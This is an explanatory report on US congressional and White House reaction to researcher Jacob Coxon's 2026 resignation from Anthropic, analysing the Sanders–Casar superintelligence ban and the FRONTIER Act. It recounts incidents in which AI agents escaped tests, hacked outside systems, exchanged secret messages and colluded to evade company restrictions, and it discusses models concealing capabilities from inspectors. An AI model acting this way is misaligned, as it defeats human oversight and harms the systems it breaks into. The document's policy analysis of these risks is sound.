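# US political reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation: Congress, Senator Blackburn and President Trump

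## Coxon's resignation and federal AI policy before it

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading American AI developer. He accused it and its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of "gambling with our lives". His accusation spread much further than those made in similar earlier resignations, and within days Congress and the White House were arguing about it. Some lawmakers proposed a pause, meaning a legal halt to developing AI beyond a set level until stated conditions are met. Others wanted federal safety rules without a pause. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, urged Congress to act, and President Donald Trump called the alarm a hoax and a "sick conspiracy".

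The dispute is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and what may follow them. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks, though the bills in Congress each have their own definition. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop.

### What Coxon and his colleagues wrote

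Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Coxon worked on making models more capable and was not one of the companies' safety researchers.

Coxon gave his reasons in a series of posts on X. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly", as Nolan (2026) recounted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as careful. He also wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and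 that executives who sound measured in the press admit to fear in private. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) quoted posts in which he wrote that coming systems would be able to "hack anything" and acquire "real power and resources".

According to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought that the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure around it and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He did not call the safety work fake.

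In an interview the next day, Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive inside the company and helped justify pressing on. He revealed no hidden misconduct at Anthropic, although the headline called him a whistleblower. He predicted how competition would affect a well-meaning company and described what his colleagues say in private.

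Coxon's finances are slightly relevant to his credibility. Anthropic employees keep their stock only if they stay six months, and he left two months before that. He still held equity in OpenAI, which may matter to critics who think talk of danger inflates AI companies' value.

Coxon's testimony was harder to dismiss because he was not alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, replied the same night that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so.

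Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment, and nobody has a method for measuring such a probability, but other researchers have given similar estimates. Nolan cited a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. These answers are inconsistent, because a disaster from one named cause cannot be likelier than the same disaster from any cause, and this suggests that all of these numbers are rough.

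Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote the fullest explanation of the three, in a personal capacity. In general, he said, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe that less responsible rivals would otherwise build the technology less safely or abuse it. Engineers cannot program a model to behave well as they would ordinary software. Their training methods nudge it towards better behavior, but none works robustly. Insofar as there is a plan, Marks wrote, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment that they can align their own successors better than people can align today's systems.

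VandeHei and Allen conceded that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but added that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded more and more frightened to them for months. The statements are good evidence of what well-placed researchers believe, but weaker evidence that those beliefs are correct.

### Why it landed in September

By the evening of 9 September, Coxon's post had more than 115 million views, according to Mills. MPR News carried an Associated Press report that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but that is probably too high, since one person can account for several views. Earlier warnings drew far fewer views. Jan Leike's post with a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg (2026),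 who makes these comparisons in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, doubted that Coxon's argument was any different.

Lichtenberg thought the audience had changed. During 2026, Americans had turned against data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. In one recent poll, 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and two others found at least 71% opposed to one in their own area. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved over the summer to pause or restrict construction. Lichtenberg also raised the less flattering possibility of what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whatever the evidence. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so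 the view count isn't evidence of whether Coxon was right.

Over the summer, AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke out of test environments at more than one company and got into outside computer systems without being told to. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their testing and training while they investigated. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies (more than 1,300 by Nolan's count), including Marks, signed a letter asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

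OpenAI was already under pressure when it asked Congress for binding national rules on 9 September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, proposed "capability-based" regulation, meaning that a company's obligations would depend on what its models can do. The request covered testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and required pre-release evaluations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety requirements* (2026) noted that the company wanted Congress to act before it adjourned and promised to keep supporting state bills until then. Nolan reported that, on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told journalists it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

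Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up (Amodei, 2026). He asked for slower progress, not a pause, and wrote that progress "will still seem fast". His reasons were AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and the summer's attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be "capable of taking over the entire internet".

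Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei that weekend. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote, and said the companies would need the government's help with international coordination. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, also agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

Amodei had been asking for regulation since at least 2023, when he testified to the Senate, and his earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had already complained that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. The dates fit an industry response to Coxon, but the resignation may have affected the timing of the executives' offer more than its content. Karpf (2026) did not take that offer at face value. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier? Not Dario Amodei*, Karpf agreed that commercial incentives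 make the risks worse, but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether such an industry should police itself at all.

### Federal policy on the eve

Shah (2026) noted in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that Congress had yet to enact a federal framework for AI, while several states were passing their own AI laws. Much of federal AI policy rested instead on executive orders. A president can sign one without Congress, but an order can only direct how federal agencies use powers they already have, and the next president can cancel it.

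In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an order that, among many other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025.

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that sought to replace the many state AI rulebooks with a single national one. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked White House advisers to draft a proposal for Congress. The proposal mattered because a federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. An executive order doesn't have that effect, so state AI laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress replaces them.

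Trump did not issue a fuller order on AI oversight until June 2026, more than 16 months after he revoked Biden's, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Because it was an executive order, lasting new obligations for AI companies, or a national rulebook that displaced the states' rules, would still have to come from Congress.

### What a bill would need

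A bill in Congress normally goes first to a committee, and most bills never get out of committee. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whether to hold hearings and whether to bring the bill to a vote. The House of Representatives and the Senate must both pass a bill in identical form before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

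Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress in September 2026, so they chose the committee chairs, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely decided what the House would vote on. In the Senate, a simple majority can pass a bill, but ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes, and Republicans held fewer than 60 seats. An AI law would need Republican leaders willing to bring it up, Democrats willing to help it through the Senate, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

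Advocates of AI legislation had already met the first of these obstacles. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and the House Democrats Greg Casar and Lori Trahan had each called for hearings on the summer's attack, and 20 representatives had signed a letter asking Johnson to schedule some. Four days before Coxon resigned, Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that no committee was preparing a hearing. Sanders and Casar had by then also announced their bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, so the idea was already on the agenda when Coxon brought it to a far larger audience.

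Congress also had little time. Irwin counted about eight weeks of sittings left for the Senate and six for the House. Only three of the Senate's weeks and one of the House's fell before the midterm elections on 3 November. Congress usually spends much of the period after an election on the annual defense bill, to which members can sometimes attach other measures. Any bill that had not passed when this Congress ended in early January 2027 would have to be reintroduced. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that many Democrats were already speaking of AI as work for 2027, should they win a majority.

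### Main events, 8 to 16 September 2026

- 8 September: Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. Hubinger and Marks backed him that night.
- 9 September: OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI.
- 10 September: Lichtenberg reported that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell".
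- 11 September: Solender reported that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action, and that congressional leaders showed little urgency.
- 12 September: Amodei published his essay. Altman and Musk expressed agreement over the weekend.
- 14 September: Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Microsoft published a code of conduct meant to keep humans in control of AI. The Senate's summer recess ended.
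- 15–16 September: The House was in its last scheduled week before the election, with a narrow bill on data centers on Johnson's agenda.

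## The proposal to pause advanced AI

On 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill to halt the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator existed to oversee it. Sanders had wanted some kind of pause since at least March, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed a moratorium on AI data centers. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* called that bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The September bill added a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for one, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

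Coxon's warning brought the bill a bigger audience and probably some useful allies. Sanders promoted it again that week, and he and Casar introduced it on 23 September, with the Senate version numbered S. 5493. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several current employees of AI companies endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that people should not be "playing such games" with it. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking personally, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Coxon may have made it easier for them to speak up, but more than a thousand of their colleagues had already signed July's letter about pacing AI.

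The warning did little to improve the bill's chances. Irwin had judged on 4 September that it would not advance, and almost three weeks later Cappelletti still thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats weren't united behind Coxon. The senior Democrat on one committee, who asked not to be named, told Solender: "I think he's wrong." The warning also had little effect on the bill's contents, since the summary that the sponsors published on 3 September already included the ban, the pause, the new department and the prison terms.

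### The case for stopping first

Sanders argued that it is irresponsible to let AI companies make the technology more powerful when their own leaders acknowledge that they don't fully understand it and are losing control of it. Casar complained that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck".

The sponsors' main evidence was the summer's breakouts. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, described more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet on their own, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also cited the use of AI to create new viruses, which the sponsors feared could lead to biological weapons.

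Sanders and Casar also said that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had not taken "meaningful steps" to honor their own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" of systems it could not make safe, OpenAI had said it would "halt further development", and Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause or delay models that outpaced its safeguards. The criticism is a little unfair, because OpenAI and Anthropic did halt some work over the summer, although each decided for itself when to stop and restart.

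Coxon had said that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. Even a conscientious company loses ground to its rivals if it pauses alone, but a law could make all American developers pause together. A pause would also allow rules to be in place before the next generation of models. A new agency could easily take a year or more to hire experts and write regulations, and without a pause it would be writing them for models that were already out of date.

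Amodei had asked only for slower progress. Sanders replied that easing off the accelerator is not enough for a driver heading for a cliff: "You hit the brakes" (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). In November, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, predicted very rapid progress, with a possible takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). This is one expert's forecast, but if it is even roughly right, rules that take two years to write would come too late.

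### What the bill would do

The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. According to Stan, a system would count as superintelligence if it outperformed human thinking in "most domains or tasks", or if it could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power.

It would also ban systems that show early signs of superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include getting around restrictions to hack into computers, deceiving humans, modifying its own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess,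 fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics, and using it only inside the company would count as deploying it.

The pause is a separate, temporary measure that applies to "advanced AI". Stan reported that the sponsors define this as any system trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold ten times higher. OpenAI has never published a figure for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but outside estimates are about twice the bill's threshold. A pause at this level would cover almost every new frontier model. Casar stressed that it would not cover all AI and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Specialized medical models generally use far less computing power than the threshold.

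The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The department would be a cabinet-level agency advised by a board of outside experts. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, said the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that it would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

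Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compared to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the September summary called a "corporate death penalty", a common phrase for taking away a company's right to do business. Reason pointed out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway, so an executive could be convicted without having intended to build a banned system.

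Roll Call's report on the launch named no backers in Congress besides the two sponsors. It also quoted Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, but he asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", a much smaller request than a ban.

### A company about to train a new model

Suppose the bill became law just as a company was getting ready to train its next frontier model on 100,000 chips. If each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the whole cluster does 4 × 10^19, and it would reach 10^25 in 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. Frontier training runs usually last for weeks or months, so the company would know in advance that it was going to cross the line. It would have to do the following:

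1. **Hold off.** The company could not start the run. It could still train models that stayed below 10^25 operations, so long as they had none of the precursor traits.
2. **Wait for the department.** Congress would have to fund it, and the Senate would have to confirm a secretary. The pause has conditions for ending but no fixed date, so a slow start would prolong it. A president who disliked the pause would have a reason to staff the department quickly and write lenient rules.
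3. **Get a charter and submit a plan.** Any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit its plans before development began.
4. **Train the model and test it for the precursor traits.** If the finished model could greatly accelerate AI research, for instance, the company could not legally keep it, even for its own staff.
5. **Get final approval.** The department would have to approve the model before the company released it to the public.

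Step 4 is the hardest for the company, because nobody can reliably predict before training a model everything it will be able to do. The company could follow every instruction up to that point and still end up with an illegal model. Whether its executives had been reckless might depend on what their earlier, smaller models had shown. The company would also have to test its existing models, since the ban on precursor traits covers possession.

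### The Pro-Human AI Assembly

On 15 September, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser and prominent right-wing populist, appeared at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, lists the assembly among its projects. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also spoke there and said her bill, which contains no pause, should "just be the start", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

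Sanders and Bannon are rarely on the same side, but both distrust the large technology companies, and their appearance together suggests that alarm about AI doesn't follow the usual party lines. But Bannon held no office, so he couldn't vote on a bill, and Trahan's presence shows that the people who appeared together didn't all agree on one. On the same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because he thought it would make the country lose its edge over China. Sanders hosted a briefing by AI experts for his fellow senators on 16 September, but Republican senators who wanted legislation mostly discussed testing and industry-led standards.

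Casar seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought this bill might even attract Republican support.

### Whether the law can define what it bans

In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) agrees with much of the proposal. He has supported a federal AI agency since 2023 and thinks a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, may be necessary. But he called the bill naive about how hard it is to measure AI's abilities. A model can beat experts on an exam yet still fail at ordinary work, and the phrase "most domains or tasks" means little until somebody decides which tasks count and which humans to compare the model with.

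The sponsors appear to have tightened this definition. Their September summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, while according to Stan, the introduced text covers systems that beat humans at most tasks. On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly equals human reasoning. Prosecutors could have argued that Astra was already illegal under the September wording, but that argument would be harder to make under the later text.

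Reason argued that the list of precursor traits would outlaw the leading models already in use. It cited the sponsors' own press release, which said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list.

Evidence from inside Anthropic mostly supports Reason's reading. The company reported that in August AI did 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. In November the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to using AI in research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report, concluded in *AI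 is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had apparently crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that superintelligence is close, interpreted Anthropic's figures differently. He argued that handing individual tasks to AI is not the same as automating the whole research process, and that people remain the bottleneck. The bill forbids building a system able to either "automate" or "greatly accelerate" research. Narayanan's argument might help a company accused of the first, but it would help less against the second.

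So the bill would probably ban some current models, which makes it hard to describe as a pause on new development. Someone who shares Coxon's fears might accept a ban on current models, but the sponsors have not clearly argued for one. Casar's narrower bill could avoid this problem if it defined what it bans well enough. Narayanan also thinks a closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, is a more practical target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence. But when asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, and Reason found that the existing bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

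By comparison, a threshold of 10^25 operations is clear, and a company can calculate before training whether it will cross it. But the threshold measures the size of the training run rather than the danger of the resulting model. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually lets through more capable models.

Marcus preferred a standard from Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Developers could build systems beyond the current frontier only once they had demonstrated to a capable independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control them. This would give companies a reason to work on safety, whereas a permanent ban would leave them nothing to aim for unless Congress repealed it. The authority would still have to decide how much assurance was enough. The institute's *AI Threat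 Prevention Act*, a related proposal published on 4 December, would require independent testing before anyone used or deployed these systems and ban the most dangerous ones.

### Whether anyone could check

Inspectors would find the pause easier to enforce than the ban on precursor traits. The largest training runs need huge data centers full of specialized chips, which are hard to hide. A department with access to these data centers could compare a company's records with its chips and electricity use. It would have more trouble with companies that improved a model through many smaller rounds of training, each under the limit, unless its rules counted the rounds together.

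Dangerous traits leave no such trail, so inspectors have to find them by testing, and a model that can deceive people might also conceal what it can do. Irwin reported that Astra was much harder to monitor than OpenAI's previous models. Sanders and Casar used the breakout to argue for the bill, but it also raises doubts about inspection. If OpenAI needed nearly two weeks to notice what its own agents were doing, an outside inspector could easily miss it too. The sponsors' answer is to have a department with its own scientific advisers monitor models continuously, from development onwards. That is better than relying on the companies' word, but the department would need testing methods that the companies don't yet have.

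Checking other countries would be harder still. Jack Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that the research organization RAND recommended that the United States build technology to verify possible AI agreements, which suggests that the existing tools are not good enough. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements and use export controls, but the pause at home would not depend on either. Casar acknowledged that people in the industry objected to a mandatory pause without an international deal. He replied that letting companies set voluntary limits according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for binding American companies, but it leaves open how Washington would know whether foreign ones had stopped.

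## Bills for federal safety rules without a pause

Sanders and Casar launched their pause bill with no other named backers in Congress. After Coxon resigned, dozens of members called for some kind of action, and the bills that benefited most would regulate AI companies without halting their work. Reuters, in *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), judged the reaction broader than the response to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, because it drew in lawmakers who seldom argue forcefully about AI. Democrats led the calls, and a smaller number of Republicans joined them.

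The Republicans who spoke up differed in what they wanted. Luna asked Johnson to convene a "special session on AI" while the House was away for the week. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas was more cautious, writing that "Congress cannot ignore the realities of AI". In July he had co-sponsored a bill on kill switches, which let humans shut down an AI system. In a statement included in the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), he said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", and asked for "achievable policy".

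Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A special session would also have needed a bill that enough members could agree on. Members had introduced dozens of bills across the two chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

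### What the resignation changed

Four bipartisan proposals stood out in September, in addition to Senator Blackburn's broader bill. Work on all four began before Coxon resigned. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced theirs almost a year earlier. The FRONTIER Act and the kill switch bill date from 23 July. The fourth, from Senate Majority Leader John Thune, was still unreleased, but he had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while".

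The summer's AI breakouts did more than Coxon to shape the case for these bills. In the week of 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the breakout when she helped introduce the FRONTIER Act that Thursday. Representative Ted Lieu, the California Democrat behind the kill switch bill, was already calling for a law "this year" on 6 August (Office of Rep. Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). His bill may predate OpenAI's disclosure, since its printed text has a drafting date of 13 July.

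Coxon gave the sponsors a bigger audience. Solender wrote that the warnings had "breathed new life into" the existing proposals, and Lieu and Trahan both spent the following week promoting theirs. That week, Representatives Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, also began forming a caucus for small AI businesses, with a federal framework among its aims.

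Hawley also opened an investigation into OpenAI. According to Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*, he did so in light of Coxon's concerns, but the investigation was about the July attack. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that he sent Sam Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless". It's hard to say how much of this would have happened without the resignation, because OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules in the same week and the attack was reason enough for questions.

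Solender noted that Congress tends to cooperate across party lines after a crisis, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that followed the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The comparison slightly overstates the AI bills' chances, because those crises had already done obvious and enormous harm, whereas Coxon was mostly warning about future harm.

### The FRONTIER Act

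The most comprehensive of the published proposals is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Two other Republicans and two other Democrats introduced it with them. This is the July version of the bill, which Trahan later revised. In September, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing about AI.

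The text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. That is ten times the pause bill's threshold, so the imaginary company with 100,000 chips would reach it in about 29 days instead of three. Crossing it would be legal, but it would bring duties that grow with the size of the company:

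- Any company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases it, including its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also tell the Commerce Department about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning of it. Loss of control counts as one, and so does theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
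- A company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, with revenue above $50 million, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. An independent auditor must check every year that it has done so. The company must register with the department and report about every three months on the risks from models it uses internally.
- A company that has spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

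The auditor only has to compare a company's conduct with its own framework, but the verifier has to decide whether the framework is any good. Verifiers would have access to unredacted records and to staff, cover internal use as well as public releases, and report at least every six months. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license verifiers and set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Fines for breaking these rules could reach $1 million per violation per day.

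The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A verifier would then ask whether the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk, but the bill does not say how to weigh them. The question is sensible for a model that might help a criminal, but much harder to answer for one that might cure diseases and that Hubinger, for example, thinks has some chance of killing everyone.

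Other parts of the verification system look weaker than the sponsors' description suggests. After a critical report, the company would have 14 days to tell the verifier what corrective action it has taken or "intends to take". The bill itself doesn't require the company to follow the verifier's advice, and later regulations would decide when correction is compulsory. Verifiers that missed a danger would be immune from nearly all lawsuits, although they could lose their licenses. The under secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds but never lower them, so if more efficient training brought models below the thresholds, only Congress could make the bill cover them again.

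### How Commerce could stop a model

The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called this emergency power unique, although the kill switch bill has a similar one. The procedure would run as follows:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The company normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close for that.
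2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The government must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model suspended, the secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order before then.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding each time.

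So the government could keep a model out of use for about four and a half months before it had to justify the suspension again. The company could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order would normally stay in force during the case. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

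This kind of suspension would partly answer the case for a pause, because the government could halt one dangerous model without halting the industry. But it would work only if someone recognized the danger in time and was willing to act. Under the bill, the secretary "may" issue an order, and the secretary works for the president, so the power might go unused under a president who thinks the danger is a hoax.

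The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. In June, the Commerce Department temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models using export controls. Under the bill, the company could go to court if officials tried that again because of such a risk.

The emergency power has no delayed start, but the rest of the bill would take longer to apply. Companies would have a year from enactment to publish their frameworks. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules for verifiers, and verification would become compulsory for the largest developers at least a year after the department licensed the first verifier. Had Congress passed the bill in September, verification might not have been compulsory before 2028.

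### State law under the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets no end date for overriding state laws, so much of the coverage was wrong on this point, or at least out of date. In June, the same six members had released a 269-page discussion draft, which is bill text published for comment before formal introduction. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the draft as overriding state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call still gave the three-year figure for the FRONTIER Act on 15 September.

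The subject matter had become narrower. States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. They could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether existing laws are covered. The sponsors evidently meant to cover them, because the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws they were targeting. In return, state attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules.

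The ban on state rules would begin with enactment, but most of the federal duties that replace them would begin a year or more later, which could leave a gap.

The sponsors' best argument is that the bill might pass. Subramanyam, who called the situation a "four-alarm fire", admitted that the text was "not perfect" but wanted something that "can actually pass this Congress", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that the bill would affect only a handful of companies and spare smaller ones the paperwork. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, preferred one set of rules to a "fifty-state patchwork". The single standard and the focus on the largest developers give Republicans reasons to vote for regulation, while Democrats get mandatory outside checks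 on companies.

### Testing by the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, is less ambitious. Its sponsors wanted the government to find out what advanced AI can do before Congress set permanent rules. When they introduced it in September 2025, they presented it as a way to get "real transparency" about risks growing "unchecked and underreported", according to the Office of Sen. Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025).

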